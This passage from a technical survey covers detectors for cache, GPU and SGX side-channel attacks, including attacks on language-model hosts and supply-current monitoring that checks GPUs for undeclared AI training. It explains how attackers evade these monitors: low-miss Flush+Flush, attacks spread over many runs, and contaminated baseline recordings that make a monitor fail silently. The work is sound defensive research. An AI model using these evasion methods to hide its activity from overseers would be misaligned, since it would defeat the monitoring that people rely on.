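Briongos and Malagón attacked three encryption programs (AES, RSA and ElGamal) with Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe and Flush+Flush, and CacheShield detected every attack. They had designed it using only AES and RSA, so the ElGamal result suggests that the method also works on other encryption software. The false positive rate depended heavily on what else was running. On a desktop processor, it was 0.3% to 4.5% when a database test or streaming video ran alongside the victim, and 11.1% to 21.4% alongside a program that read and wrote up to 2 gigabytes of memory. On a larger server, the rate was only 0.1% to 5.9% while 13 other programs competed for memory.

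### Forecasting the next reading

Some harmless programs have large but regular swings in their counts. A web server, for example, may cause a similar burst of misses each time it handles a certain kind of request. A forecasting detector learns such patterns from harmless programs, predicts the next reading, and scores the prediction error. An expected burst therefore produces a low score even if the count is high.

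In FortuneTeller, Gulmezoglu and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, a type that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It takes the last 100 readings of the three counters, at one reading per millisecond, and predicts the next. The error is the average squared difference

e = (1/m) × Σ (predicted count − actual count)²

over the m = 3 counters. The detector raises an alarm only if the error stays above a limit for a whole decision window, which was 50 consecutive readings on a server and 60 on a laptop. A single reading that matches the forecast therefore prevents an alarm until a full window of bad forecasts has passed.

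The network trained on 10 million readings from harmless activity, including standard performance tests, 100 websites, a web server, a database and office programs. Training took about four days. Gulmezoglu and colleagues then tested the network against Flush+Reload, Flush+Flush, Prime+Probe, Spectre, Meltdown, Rowhammer (which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells) and ZombieLoad (which reads leftover data inside the processor). The cache attacks targeted arbitrary blocks of memory rather than any particular program.

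They set the limit so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal. Both were about 0.12% per second on the server, and the laptop's false-alarm rate was 0.09%. These rates would still mean many false alarms a day on a machine that runs constantly. Prime+Probe was the hardest attack to detect on the server because it affects only a few cache sets and causes fewer misses. Adding pauses to the cache attacks didn't help the attacker, since the stopping and starting made the counts harder to predict.

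The false-alarm figures may be somewhat better than they would be in practice, because the harmless test programs included the ones used for training, and the choice of limit relied on attack data even though the training did not. The network was also too slow to keep up in real time without faster hardware or fewer readings, since each forecast took 2 milliseconds and new readings arrived every millisecond.

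An Intel patent, Chen, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and Apparatus for Detecting a Side Channel Attack*, scores the errors differently. After training, the detector makes forecasts for further harmless data and records the average error μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how much the errors vary and which ones tend to occur together. For a new error e, it calculates how probable such an error would be in normal operation. If errors follow a normal distribution, the probability falls as

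(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

rises. In plain terms, an error counts for more on a counter that is usually easy to predict. FortuneTeller gives every counter's squared error the same weight.

Chen and colleagues favor the gated recurrent unit, a simpler recurrent network, because it runs faster. They suggest using a slower, more accurate network to recheck cases where the error is slightly above the limit. Gulmezoglu and colleagues' results support this arrangement. On their server, the simpler network took 1.7 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 2 for the slower one, but its error rates were twice as high.

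### One-class models

FortuneTeller is a one-class detector in the sense that it trains only on harmless activity. Simpler one-class models ignore the order of the readings and draw a boundary around the normal ones. A common choice, the one-class support vector machine, computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − r

for a new reading x, which here is a set of several counts taken at the same time. The xᵢ are harmless training readings that define the boundary, and wᵢ are their weights. K measures similarity, and with the usual choice it is near 1 for readings that are close together and near 0 for those far apart. The detector flags x if f(x) is negative, meaning that x does not resemble the normal readings enough. The builder chooses beforehand roughly what share of the training readings may fall outside the boundary, which also gives a first idea of the false-positive rate.

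Gulmezoglu and colleagues trained such a model on half of their harmless data, using L1 misses, L3 hits and total L3 accesses. It detected only 72% of attacks, failing completely on Flush+Flush and Rowhammer, and flagged 27.5% of harmless activity. The harmless programs ranged from encryption software to a web server, and a boundary wide enough to include them all also included some attacks. A separate model for each program might do better because each boundary could be tighter, but the operator would need to maintain every model.

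On the same data, their version of CacheShield's method detected 90% of attacks with 3% false positives, and FortuneTeller detected 99.6% with 0.2%. The comparison favors FortuneTeller because they gave CacheShield's method counts from the whole machine, where misses rarely drop to zero, although Briongos and Malagón had designed it to monitor a single victim program. The gap between FortuneTeller and the one-class support vector machine is more informative, since both learned from machine-wide counts of harmless programs. That gap suggests that much of the information useful for detecting attacks is in the order of the readings.

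### Supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier trains on examples of both harmless programs and attacks, each with the correct label. The simplest kind, logistic regression, gives every count a weight and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until p is close to 1 for the attacks and close to 0 for the harmless examples. The detector raises an alarm if p exceeds a chosen limit. A neural network applies many such weighted sums in layers, so it can learn that a high count is suspicious only when another count is also high.

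CacheGuardian-Sentinel, the detector that Kosasih tested at different intervals, reads five L1 and L2 cache events for every running process and passes them to a neural network. With readings every 100 milliseconds, it detected all 1,000 attack runs and flagged none of the 1,000 harmless ones. It needed up to 300 milliseconds to identify an attack, which is much too slow to protect a single RSA decryption but fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for minutes.

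The detector's perfect score is limited evidence of how well it works, because the tests covered few attacks and few harmless programs. The attacks were published demonstrations of Flush+Reload, against the encryption program GnuPG, and of Spectre. The harmless programs were a processor stress test, a compiler, GnuPG itself and a standard benchmark. Kosasih built the detector to show how easily such a system can score well on the usual tests, and was still able to get disguised attacks past it.

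### Flush+Flush, an attack with almost no misses

The reload step in Flush+Reload causes a miss whenever the victim hasn't used the shared data, and a detector can count those misses. Gruss and colleagues avoided the reload by timing the instruction that removes data from the cache. This instruction takes slightly longer if the data is there, because the processor has to clear it from every level. If the data is absent, the instruction can stop early. The difference was only 9 to 12 clock cycles on their three test processors, but that is enough to measure.

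A Flush+Flush attacker therefore flushes the same data repeatedly. Each flush reveals whether the victim has used the data since the last one and removes it from the cache for the next measurement. The attacking program never loads the data, so it incurs no cache misses on that data.

In a test with 256 million AES encryptions, the Flush+Reload program caused about 19 million cache misses and the Prime+Probe program about 295 million. Flush+Flush caused 1,741 in 163 seconds, or about 11 a second, compared with HexPADS's limit of 500,000. Its cache references also stayed below the limit that Gruss and colleagues had set. Flush+Reload would have had to run more than a thousand times slower to get under that limit.

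The attacker gives up little in return for using Flush+Flush instead of Flush+Reload. Finding part of an AES key took 350 encryptions with Flush+Flush and 250 with Flush+Reload. In detecting a user's keystrokes, Flush+Flush was right 74.7% of the time and Flush+Reload 96.1%. Watching three memory locations at once raised Flush+Flush's accuracy above 92%.

Gruss and colleagues found no counter that would let a detector count flushes directly. One event includes flushes, but it also counts all other lookups in the last-level cache. A harmless program that kept writing data to disk scored about 160 times higher on this event than Flush+Reload did, so a detection threshold based on it would cause false alarms.

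Flush+Flush still causes cache misses in the victim, because each flush removes data that the victim may need again. CacheShield counts these misses, so it detected Flush+Flush in every test, after an average of about 3.5 milliseconds when the programs ran directly on a desktop machine. Gruss and colleagues call the attack stealthy because a detector cannot tell which program is responsible. But a victim can protect itself without knowing this, for instance by pausing or changing its key.

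### Choosing between the detectors

The figures below come from different tests and use different units. For example, CacheShield's rates are for runs of an encryption program, while HexPADS's are for runs of whole programs, both attacks and harmless ones.

| Detector | Training data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Target of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (HexPADS, retested by Kosasih) | None, limits set by hand | 86.1% | 0% | GnuPG and a Spectre demonstration |
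| Cumulative sum (CacheShield) | None, only starting values | 100% | 0.1% to 21.4% | AES, RSA and ElGamal |
| Forecasting (FortuneTeller, comparison test) | Harmless activity | 99.6% | 0.2% | Arbitrary memory and planted secrets |
| One-class support vector machine (same comparison test) | Harmless activity | 72.2% | 27.5% | Arbitrary memory and planted secrets |
| Supervised classifier (CacheGuardian-Sentinel) | Labeled harmless programs and attacks | 100% | 0% | GnuPG and a Spectre demonstration |

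Supervised classifiers are the most likely to miss new attacks, as signature-based detectors generally are. Forecasting did better in the one real test of this, when FortuneTeller detected ZombieLoad, an attack published after Gulmezoglu and colleagues had chosen their counters. CacheShield should catch any new attack that causes enough cache misses in the victim, whatever the attacking program looks like.

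All five approaches still depend on the attack changing the counts, so a better classifier can't help when the counts don't change. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, hid an attack inside a modified harmless program and found no statistically significant change in the counters.

Changing workloads cause problems for every detector, though in different ways. Chiappetta, Savas and Yilmaz (2015), in *Real time detection of cache-based side-channel attacks using Hardware Performance Counters*, reported no false positives in their test environment. When Gulmezoglu and colleagues rebuilt one of the paper's methods and included a web server and browser videos among the harmless programs, it had a false-positive rate of 21% and missed 37% of attacks. After a software update, an operator can adjust a fixed threshold or an allowance in minutes. A forecasting model may need new recordings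 and several days of training, and a supervised classifier may need new attack recordings as well.

The simpler detectors also make it easier to investigate an alarm. HexPADS can report that a certain process missed on 85% of its cache accesses, which an administrator can check. A cumulative sum can be used to estimate when the attack started, which is just after the score was last at zero. In the invented series with an allowance of 2, this correctly gives reading 7 as the start. A forecasting detector can show which counter it predicted badly, but not why the forecast was wrong. A neural classifier produces only a probability unless the builder adds separate tools to explain it.

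When a victim's miss count is normally close to zero, a cumulative sum on the victim's own counters is probably the best method to try first. It needs no attack data, reacts within milliseconds and catches Flush+Flush. Forecasting is worth the extra work when the normal counts are high but regular.

### When the victim is a language model

None of the tests described here of HexPADS, CacheShield, FortuneTeller and CacheGuardian-Sentinel used a neural network or a language model as the victim. A rough calculation shows that their detection rates may be weak evidence of how well they would detect attacks on a model that runs on the processor.

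If a small model with 1 billion one-byte parameters uses all of them for every token, the processor has to read about 1 gigabyte per token, far more than fits in the cache. Processors usually fetch memory in 64-byte pieces, so each token requires about 15.6 million fetches. At ten tokens a second, that is about 156 million fetches a second, or 15,600 in each of CacheShield's 100-microsecond readings.

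The attacked RSA program had about 2,600 misses per decryption, or 10 to 15 per reading. A similar attack on the model would change the total by about 0.1%. The actual percentage might be higher, because processors often fetch data before a program asks for it, and some counters leave out those early fetches. But even if 95% of the fetches went uncounted, the attack would add less than 2%, which is within the range of variation that Das and colleagues warn about.

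The model could also set off false alarms by itself, because it would probably exceed HexPADS's limit of 500,000 misses a second and would cause few page faults once its weights are in memory. CacheShield's formula has a more basic problem because it uses zero as the normal count. If the model produced a steady stream of misses, the formula's estimate of the attack level would settle at the model's ordinary level, and every normal reading would look like an attack. A cumulative sum with a measured baseline would avoid this, but its allowance would have to cover the model's normal variation, which could easily be larger than the attack's effect on the count.

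Forecasting may work better for such a victim. A model that uses all its weights reads them in much the same order for every token, so its memory traffic should be fairly regular. Prompt length and the number of requests processed together would still change the pattern, so the forecaster's training data would have to cover the range of both.

A model can also interfere with a detector that protects another program. CacheShield had its worst results, with up to 21.4% false positives, when a harmless program running alongside the victim read and wrote up to 2 gigabytes of memory. A language model on the same processor would put a similar or heavier load on the shared cache.

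The signal should be clearer when the model runs on a GPU and the processor only handles its text, though the choice of counter matters. Weiss and colleagues attacked this text handling, reconstructing answers from the processor's table lookups. Their attack refills the L1 data cache, which pushes the victim's data out of L1 but mostly leaves it in L2 or L3. Its Flush+Reload step can cause a last-level miss only when the model looks up a token, perhaps a few dozen times a second, so nearly all of CacheShield's readings would contain no last-level misses and its score would stay at zero. A detector for this attack would need to count L1 data-cache misses, either in the program that converts tokens to text or in whatever shares its core.

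## Monitoring shared GPUs

CPU counters don't record what happens when two tenants compete on the GPU that runs a language model. GPUs have their own counters and sensors, which a host can use in much the same way. But attackers can use them too, so NVIDIA, which makes most data center GPUs, limits who can read them.

### What a host can record

A program uses a GPU by launching kernels, functions that thousands of threads carry out in parallel. The threads run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own small L1 cache, and all SMs share an L2 cache and the GPU's memory. Two programs that run at the same time can therefore compete for resources inside an SM, space in the L2 cache, or access to memory.

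GPU performance counters record much of this. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists 82 countable events on NVIDIA's 2017 Volta chips, including executed instructions, L2 misses, memory reads and writes, and traffic on PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Some events are counted separately for every SM, so one reading of executed instructions on a Tesla V100 is 80 numbers. The profiling software cannot read every combination of events together, so anyone building a detector has to choose a few, as on a CPU.

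The host can also read a GPU's power, temperature, clock speed and PCIe traffic through NVML, NVIDIA's management software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) puts the update rate at tens of readings a second. Many kernels finish in under a millisecond, so each reading averages over a lot of work. An external probe on the GPU's power supply can take millions of readings a second, but it measures only the current.

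Tenants can also compete outside the GPU. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated side-channel attacks through contention on the links between NVIDIA GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between two GPUs with no direct link. Both exchange data with the host's memory, and a spy on one GPU can time its own work to learn how much of that memory the victim's transfers touch. The spy needs neither counters nor special privileges. A monitor that looks for contention inside one GPU would miss this attack because the two tenants don't share a GPU.

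### Why NVIDIA restricts the counters

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, used GPU counters to reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network that another program was running. The spy program could read counts only for its own kernels, but its cache-miss count rose whenever the victim's kernels pushed its data out of the cache. Attacks on single cache sets were difficult because so many threads shared such small caches, but total counts were enough. The researchers also found leaks through the spy's own timing and through a standard query for free GPU memory, and restricting the counters doesn't stop either leak.

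NVIDIA responded to an earlier version of this work with a security notice in November 2018, and later drivers closed the counters to ordinary users. That is still the default, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. Since the R610 driver, an administrator can grant a single account narrower permissions, with separate ones for a program's own kernels, the whole GPU and hardware tracing. A host can therefore give a monitoring program access to the counters without full control of the machine.

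The older driver setting is worth checking first, because if an administrator once used it to open the counters to all users, they stay open regardless of the new permissions. The new permissions also apply to every GPU the account can use, so a host cannot grant them for only some of them.

Even an administrator gets an incomplete record. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for Nsight Compute, its tool for examining kernels, warns that the tool cannot exclude other programs' L2 and memory traffic from a program's counts, so a host might notice heavy contention without being able to tell who is causing it. The tool is also poorly suited to continuous monitoring because it makes the examined program run its kernels one at a time. It doesn't work with NVIDIA's multi-process service, which lets several programs use a GPU simultaneously and so creates the most direct competition between tenants.

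NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into partitions, and work in one partition doesn't affect the counts in another. This makes it easier to establish a baseline but could hide an attack from another partition. *PAGE404* (2026), which presents an attack on GPU isolation, cites another such attack from the same year, *Migraine*, which exploits contention over page faults on multi-instance GPUs.

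Confidential computing removes access to the counters. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them. NVIDIA doesn't support profiling in any confidential mode. A reply to *Is "CC mode = on" available?* on NVIDIA's forum explains that a developer mode opens the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, the check customers use to confirm that the protections are on.

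NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list the standard function for timing GPU work as unsupported in confidential modes, though it might return in a later release. In the August release, each GPU belonged to a single confidential virtual machine, so different customers didn't share a GPU. The possible attackers are therefore the host and any other programs inside the customer's own virtual machine.

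### Separating programs that compete

Xu, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2019) designed *GPUGuard* for GPUs that run kernels from several programs at once, sometimes on the same SM. It detects contention that could carry information from one program to another through side channels or covert channels. In a covert channel, two cooperating programs pass messages by deliberately slowing each other down.

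GPUGuard's detector is a decision tree, a supervised classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its measurements, with each result determining the next test. It detected contention with 100% sensitivity and an 8.5% false-positive rate. When the detector raises an alarm, GPUGuard puts the competing programs into separate security domains at the level of the GPU where they compete, so they can keep running and share the rest of the GPU.

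Separating programs in response to an alarm makes false alarms much easier to tolerate. Separation reduced performance by 8% to 23% during an attack and had no effect when there was no alarm. If a false alarm slows programs as much as a real one, the 8.5% false-alarm rate would reduce the speed of harmless programs by 0.7% to 2% on average. An operator who terminated a customer's job at every alarm could not accept the same rate. Even while separating programs, GPUGuard was 69% to 96% faster than the obvious alternative of letting only one program use the GPU at a time.

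Looking for contention is reasonable, but finding it doesn't prove an attack, since two harmless programs that both need a lot of memory will also compete. An attack can also work without contention. GPUGuard would probably miss Timeslice-Sandwich, in which the spy program takes turns with the victim and times an empty loop.

### Comparing kernels with a reference

ShadowScope, by Almusaddar and colleagues, monitors the potential victim, recording how a trusted program's kernels normally behave and checking later runs against that record. It divides the program into segments, usually one per kernel, and compares each separately. Other work on the GPU can delay or stretch parts of a run, which would make a single recording of the whole program a poor reference.

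To find the boundaries, the researchers added a tiny marker function before and after each kernel. The marker performs atomic compare-and-swap operations, which ordinary kernels rarely use, so a spike in their count shows where a segment begins or ends. The marker can also convey the size of the kernel's input, which the checking program uses to choose the right reference.

The checking program then looks for the time shift at which the new readings x best match the reference readings y. The usual formula for the strength of such a match is the correlation coefficient

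r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 if the two series have exactly the same shape. ShadowScope accepts a segment if r is above 0.8 and raises an alarm after four rejections in a row.

The researchers tested four attacks. In a buffer overflow, the attacker writes past the end of a reserved piece of memory and makes the GPU run other code. The "mind control" attack skips layers of a neural network, which ruins its predictions. Rowhammer corrupts data in memory, and the slowdown attack blocks parts of memory to delay other programs. The researchers recorded each test program 100 times running normally and 100 times under attack, in addition to the 100 recordings used to build the reference.

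| Attack | GPU | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate for one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Mind control | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

All four of these attackers disrupt the victim or its memory, and none was trying to read a secret. A good spy disturbs the victim as little as possible. The correlation coefficient (r) could make a spy even harder to detect, because it compares the shape of the readings and ignores their size. If contention raised every reading by 10%, r would not change.

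The mind control tests used only image-recognition networks as victims: CifarNet, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet-50. The other tests used standard programs for tasks such as sorting and data compression. The 25% false-positive rate came from a sorting program whose kernels were so short that the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for each.

Sharing the GPU also makes the readings less consistent. With AlexNet running alone, repeated recordings had an average similarity of 0.982, where 1 is identical. Similarity fell to 0.953 when more copies of AlexNet ran alongside it, and to 0.897 when it ran alongside a simple program that adds lists of numbers. Almusaddar and colleagues call ShadowScope robust to this interference but acknowledge that the interference may cause more false alarms. They measured only similarity under these conditions, so how much the detection and false-positive rates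 would change is unknown.

ShadowScope is also awkward for a cloud host to deploy. NVIDIA's profiling interface can profile a program's kernels only from within that program's own context, its private workspace on the GPU, so the victim program's owner would have to install the monitor and add the markers. To avoid this and to get faster readings, the researchers designed a version that runs the checks inside the GPU. It slowed programs by 4.6% on average, but the researchers measured this only in a simulation based on the GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010.

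### Checking supply current against declared work

Software on a GPU can't interfere with the power supply as easily. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the supply current for a related problem. Under an international agreement on AI, an operator might declare that a GPU only answers users' requests, and an inspector would want to know whether it is also secretly training a model. The inspector doesn't trust the operator's software but can attach a probe to the hardware.

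Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, took about 200,000 readings a second, and recorded 23.4 hours of work by a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idle time. The undeclared work was training, and Kimpson tried five ways to disguise it, such as alternating it with decoding or running it alongside as a second program.

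The detector is a one-class model called an isolation forest. It reduces each five seconds of current to 25 numbers that describe the pattern but not the overall strength, then passes these through 500 decision trees that split the data at random values. An unusual stretch of current is isolated after few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson trained the forest only on declared work, then set the threshold so that 5% of the five-second windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it.

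For each disguise, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with decoding, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

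That last figure needs some care, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and the test covered only 28.5 minutes of decoding. The monitor raised no alarm in that time, but a test this short can't rule out a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour (the 95% upper bound), or about 150 a day.

The study also provides little evidence of how well supply current would reveal a spy. Training is heavy work, yet the least conspicuous training run had a lowest score of 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. A spy that runs a few tiny kernels would probably change the current much less. The method also depends on knowing what the GPU is supposed to be doing. A company that runs one model on its own GPUs could record all of its normal work, but a cloud host whose customers may run any program could not. The alarm means only that the work is unfamiliar. When the GPU ran harmless but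 undeclared calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

### Incomplete and contaminated baselines

Kimpson also deliberately worsened the baseline, which consisted of the recordings used to train the forest and those used to set the threshold.

| Recordings for learning | Recordings for the threshold | Undeclared training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, prefill, idle | Decoding, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
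| Decoding only | Decoding only | All windows flagged when training ran alongside decoding | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decoding only | Decoding, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Decoding, prefill, idle | Decoding, idle, and 5% training | Least conspicuous run missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before |
| Decoding, prefill, idle, and 7% training | Decoding, idle | Ordinary training of the same kind missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before |

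If a kind of normal work is absent from both parts, the detector treats it as an attack. The alarm then sounds almost constantly, so the operator soon notices. When Kimpson left out prefill, the model flagged every window of it. Prefill is limited by the GPU's arithmetic and decoding by its memory, so they load the chip quite differently, and a baseline for a language-model server should include both.

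The silent failures are more dangerous. When the threshold recordings included idle time but the learning recordings did not, the forest gave idle time high anomaly scores. Those scores raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, so hidden training scored below it and went undetected. The operator would have seen no alerts and had no reason to suspect the monitor.

An attacker can cause a silent failure by being active while the operator records the baseline. The threshold is set so that 5% of the recorded windows score above it. If 5% of the windows contain the attack, and the attack scores higher than everything else, the threshold rises into the range of the attack's scores. In Kimpson's data this took 18 windows added to 340, or a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recordings. A stricter setting is easier to contaminate. If only 1% of the windows may score above the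 threshold, about 20 seconds of training would be enough by the same reasoning.

Contaminating the recordings that the forest learns from works differently, because it leads the forest to classify the attack as normal. The amount of contamination needed depends on how closely it resembles the later attack. When ordinary training made up 7% of the recordings, it hid later training of the same kind, but it had to make up 60% to hide training that ran alongside decoding.

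An operator can look for silent failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. This test exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the one with contaminated threshold recordings, which flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and none of the disguised run. To be useful, the test job has to produce a signal about as faint as that of the faintest attack the monitor is meant to catch.

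The operator also needs recordings from more than one day. In a smaller test, Kimpson built baselines from about four minutes of decoding on a single day. These baselines flagged 29% of the decoding from other days and 11% of the rest of the same run. On a shared GPU, it is safest to record when only known programs are running, although this baseline will lack the ordinary interference between tenants and may raise more false alarms later. Recording unknown programs as well would be a mistake, because the baseline could then include a spy's activity.

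### Language models on data-center GPUs

Of the three detectors, only GPUGuard was built and tested to detect the contention that side-channel attackers exploit, and it dates from 2019, before today's language-model services. Almusaddar and colleagues consider side-channel attackers among other threats but didn't test one. Kimpson used a language model on a current data-center GPU, but was trying to detect training. None of these tests measured how often a detector would catch a spy program running alongside a busy language-model server.

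A rough calculation suggests that total memory traffic would be a poor signal, as it is on a CPU. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes of memory a second, and decoding with a large model can use much of that. The GPU's L2 cache holds about 50 megabytes. A spy program that refilled the entire cache a thousand times a second would read at most 50 gigabytes a second, or about 1% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. The server's own traffic probably varies by more than that whenever the number of simultaneous requests changes.

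A host might detect a spy program more easily by the regular timing of its activity than by the amount, but only if the host can separate that activity from the model's. Records of each program's kernel launches could make this possible, and NVIDIA's hardware-tracing permission is probably the best place to start. Many legitimate programs also launch small kernels at regular intervals, so someone would still have to measure how often this happens.

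A big model runs on several GPUs at once, and its normal traffic over the links between them could hide a spy program that measures contention on those links. Kimpson's probe covered only one GPU and missed the current that GPU drew through its PCIe slot. In confidential modes the host has no counters to read, so to protect its customers it would have to rely on signals from outside the chip, such as supply current, or leave the monitoring to the customer's own program.

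## Using a protected program's running time as an alarm

When the host may be the attacker, a protected program has to look for signs of an attack in its own running time. Single-stepping, which Park and colleagues used against neural networks in Intel SGX enclaves, leaves such signs because each interruption makes the program take longer to run.

An interruption makes the processor save the program's state, leave the enclave and hand control to the operating system, which resumes the program later. In the original SGX design, the enclave received no notification of the interruption. The program continued from the instruction where it had stopped and could detect the gap only by checking a clock.

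Total running time is too coarse a measure to reliably reveal an attack's interruptions. Suppose that a language model takes a tenth of a second per token on a 3-gigahertz processor, or 300 million clock cycles, and that this time normally varies by 1%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate in *Detecting Privileged Side-Channel Attacks in Shielded Execution with Déjà Vu* (2017) that an interruption adds at least about 2,300 cycles. Up to about 1,300 interruptions could then go unnoticed within the normal variation of a single token.

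### Déjà Vu: timing short stretches of code

Déjà Vu, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, times stretches of code so short that a single interruption stands out. It needs a clock the host can't falsify. The host controls the operating system's clock and can delay messages from a clock on the network, and the first version of SGX didn't let enclaves read the processor's own time counter. Déjà Vu therefore runs a second thread inside the enclave that does nothing but count, and the main program reads the count at the beginning and end of each stretch.

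A malicious host could try to stop this clock by interrupting the counting thread. To detect this, the thread runs mostly inside hardware transactions, which are groups of steps that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole. Even the operating system can't prevent an interruption from cancelling the transaction, and the thread records the cancellation. But the thread must briefly leave the transaction to update the count, and in tests about 4% of interruptions happened during these gaps and went undetected.

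When a developer builds the program, Déjà Vu's compiler inserts clock readings at the points where different paths through the code meet. The stretches between readings contain no loops, so their running time depends little on the input. Training runs then supply the figures for each stretch's alarm limit:

limit = (m − s) + (a − u)

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of the stretch's running time, and a and u are the average and standard deviation of the time an interruption adds. Chen and colleagues measured a as 78.14 clock ticks and u as 3.27, with each tick lasting about 30 processor cycles. If a stretch normally takes 10 ticks with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is (10 − 1) + (78.14 − 3.27), or about 84 ticks. One interruption would bring the time to about 88 ticks and raise an alarm, but a few cache misses would not.

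Déjà Vu's developers tested it on ten benchmark programs, including a neural network benchmark but no AI services. It detected at least 94% of interruptions to the main program, and at least 94% of those alarms were correct. When the host slowed the clock's processor core as far as possible and ran the program's core at full speed, Déjà Vu still detected over 91% of interruptions. Alarms about the clock itself were less reliable, with a precision as low as 78%, because other programs' activity can also cancel a transaction. The added code slowed the programs by less than 5%.

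These rates are for detecting interruptions, and most interruptions are harmless. Timers, devices and ordinary page faults cause them too, with delays similar to those from an attacker's interruptions. Chen and colleagues doubt that any program could treat every interruption as an attack. They suggest that a program with a short secret, such as an encryption key, might stop after a couple of detections in its most sensitive routine. A program that handles images or documents could tolerate more and alert an administrator when the number becomes excessive.

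Déjà Vu also asks the host to give the program its own processor cores, which reduces harmless interruptions. A host that ignores this request will set off alarms and may cause the program to shut itself down, but a malicious host could already refuse to run the program. Déjà Vu cannot detect attacks that don't interrupt the program, such as Prime+Probe on the last-level cache from another core.

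### Stealing a little in each run

Because some interruptions are normal, a monitor must tolerate a few. Jiang, Soriente and Karame (2022) showed in *On the Challenges of Detecting Side-Channel Attacks in SGX* that an attacker can stay within that tolerance by running the program many times and taking a small part of the secret each time. One of their targets was an AI system, a decision tree that recognized handwritten digits inside an SGX enclave, and the attacker tried to learn which digits it had recognized.

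| Situation | Interruptions per run | Running time | Predictions inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, quiet machine | 7.83 | 2.46 ms | |
| No attack, compiler running on the same machine | 16.74 | 2.55 ms | |
| Ordinary page-fault attack | 3,070.9 | 58.81 ms | 65.2% |
| Attack spread over many runs | 8.21 | 2.47 ms | 54.9% |

The ordinary attack made the program more than 20 times slower, so almost any monitor would catch it. The spread-out attack added, on average, fewer than one interruption every two runs, and was only about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary attack. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time.

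No limit on interruptions separated this attack from harmless activity. With a compiler running on the same machine, any limit below 17 interruptions raised a false alarm in more than 16% of harmless runs. A limit of 11 or more caught only 0.3% of attacks. A quieter machine would allow a lower limit, but the averages would still be close, at 8.21 with the attack and 7.83 without it. The program also has no trustworthy way to find out how busy the host is.

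Jiang and colleagues could not test Déjà Vu because its published code was incomplete, so they assumed a monitor that could record every run's interruptions, cache misses and total running time. Déjà Vu is more sensitive than this monitor because it times each stretch of the program separately, and it might well detect the one or two extra interruptions. But it would still have to ignore some interruptions, and the attacker needs only a few.

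T-SGX is a tool that runs the whole program in hardware transactions and counts how often each one is canceled. In tests with encryption routines as the victims, it had to tolerate at least two cancellations per transaction to avoid frequent false alarms while a compiler was running. At that setting, it missed all the spread-out attacks.

A monitor could look for a pattern across runs, since an interruption at the same sensitive point every time would be suspicious. But an enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so it must keep its records on the host's disk. SGX can encrypt the records but doesn't guarantee that they are up to date, so a malicious host can return an old copy from before the attack. The enclave could instead refuse to run without an authenticated request. That might work for a company's internal model, but a public service has to accept requests from strangers, and the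 attacker can pose as one.

### AEX-Notify: responding to every interruption

In *AEX-Notify*, Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) have the enclave respond to every interruption, so they don't need to choose a limit. They consider alarms based on the rate of interruptions impractical because harmless bursts set them off.

AEX-Notify is an addition to SGX that an enclave can switch on. After an interruption, the processor runs a small program inside the enclave, called a handler, before returning to the interrupted instruction. The handler determines which memory the next instruction needs and loads it into the cache. Single-stepping depends on that instruction being slow enough for the attacker's timer to interrupt it. With its data already in the cache, the instruction usually finishes too quickly, so the next interruption lands at an unpredictable point. The handler also adds a short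 delay at random half the time, and it is designed to hide from the host whether the program has progressed.

This method has no threshold, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense, but harmless interruptions trigger the same response as malicious ones. Resuming the enclave takes about 10,300 cycles instead of 6,500. If the operating system interrupts the program once every million cycles, the extra 3,800 cycles slow it by less than 0.4%. An attacker who tried to interrupt it at every instruction would face that delay each time.

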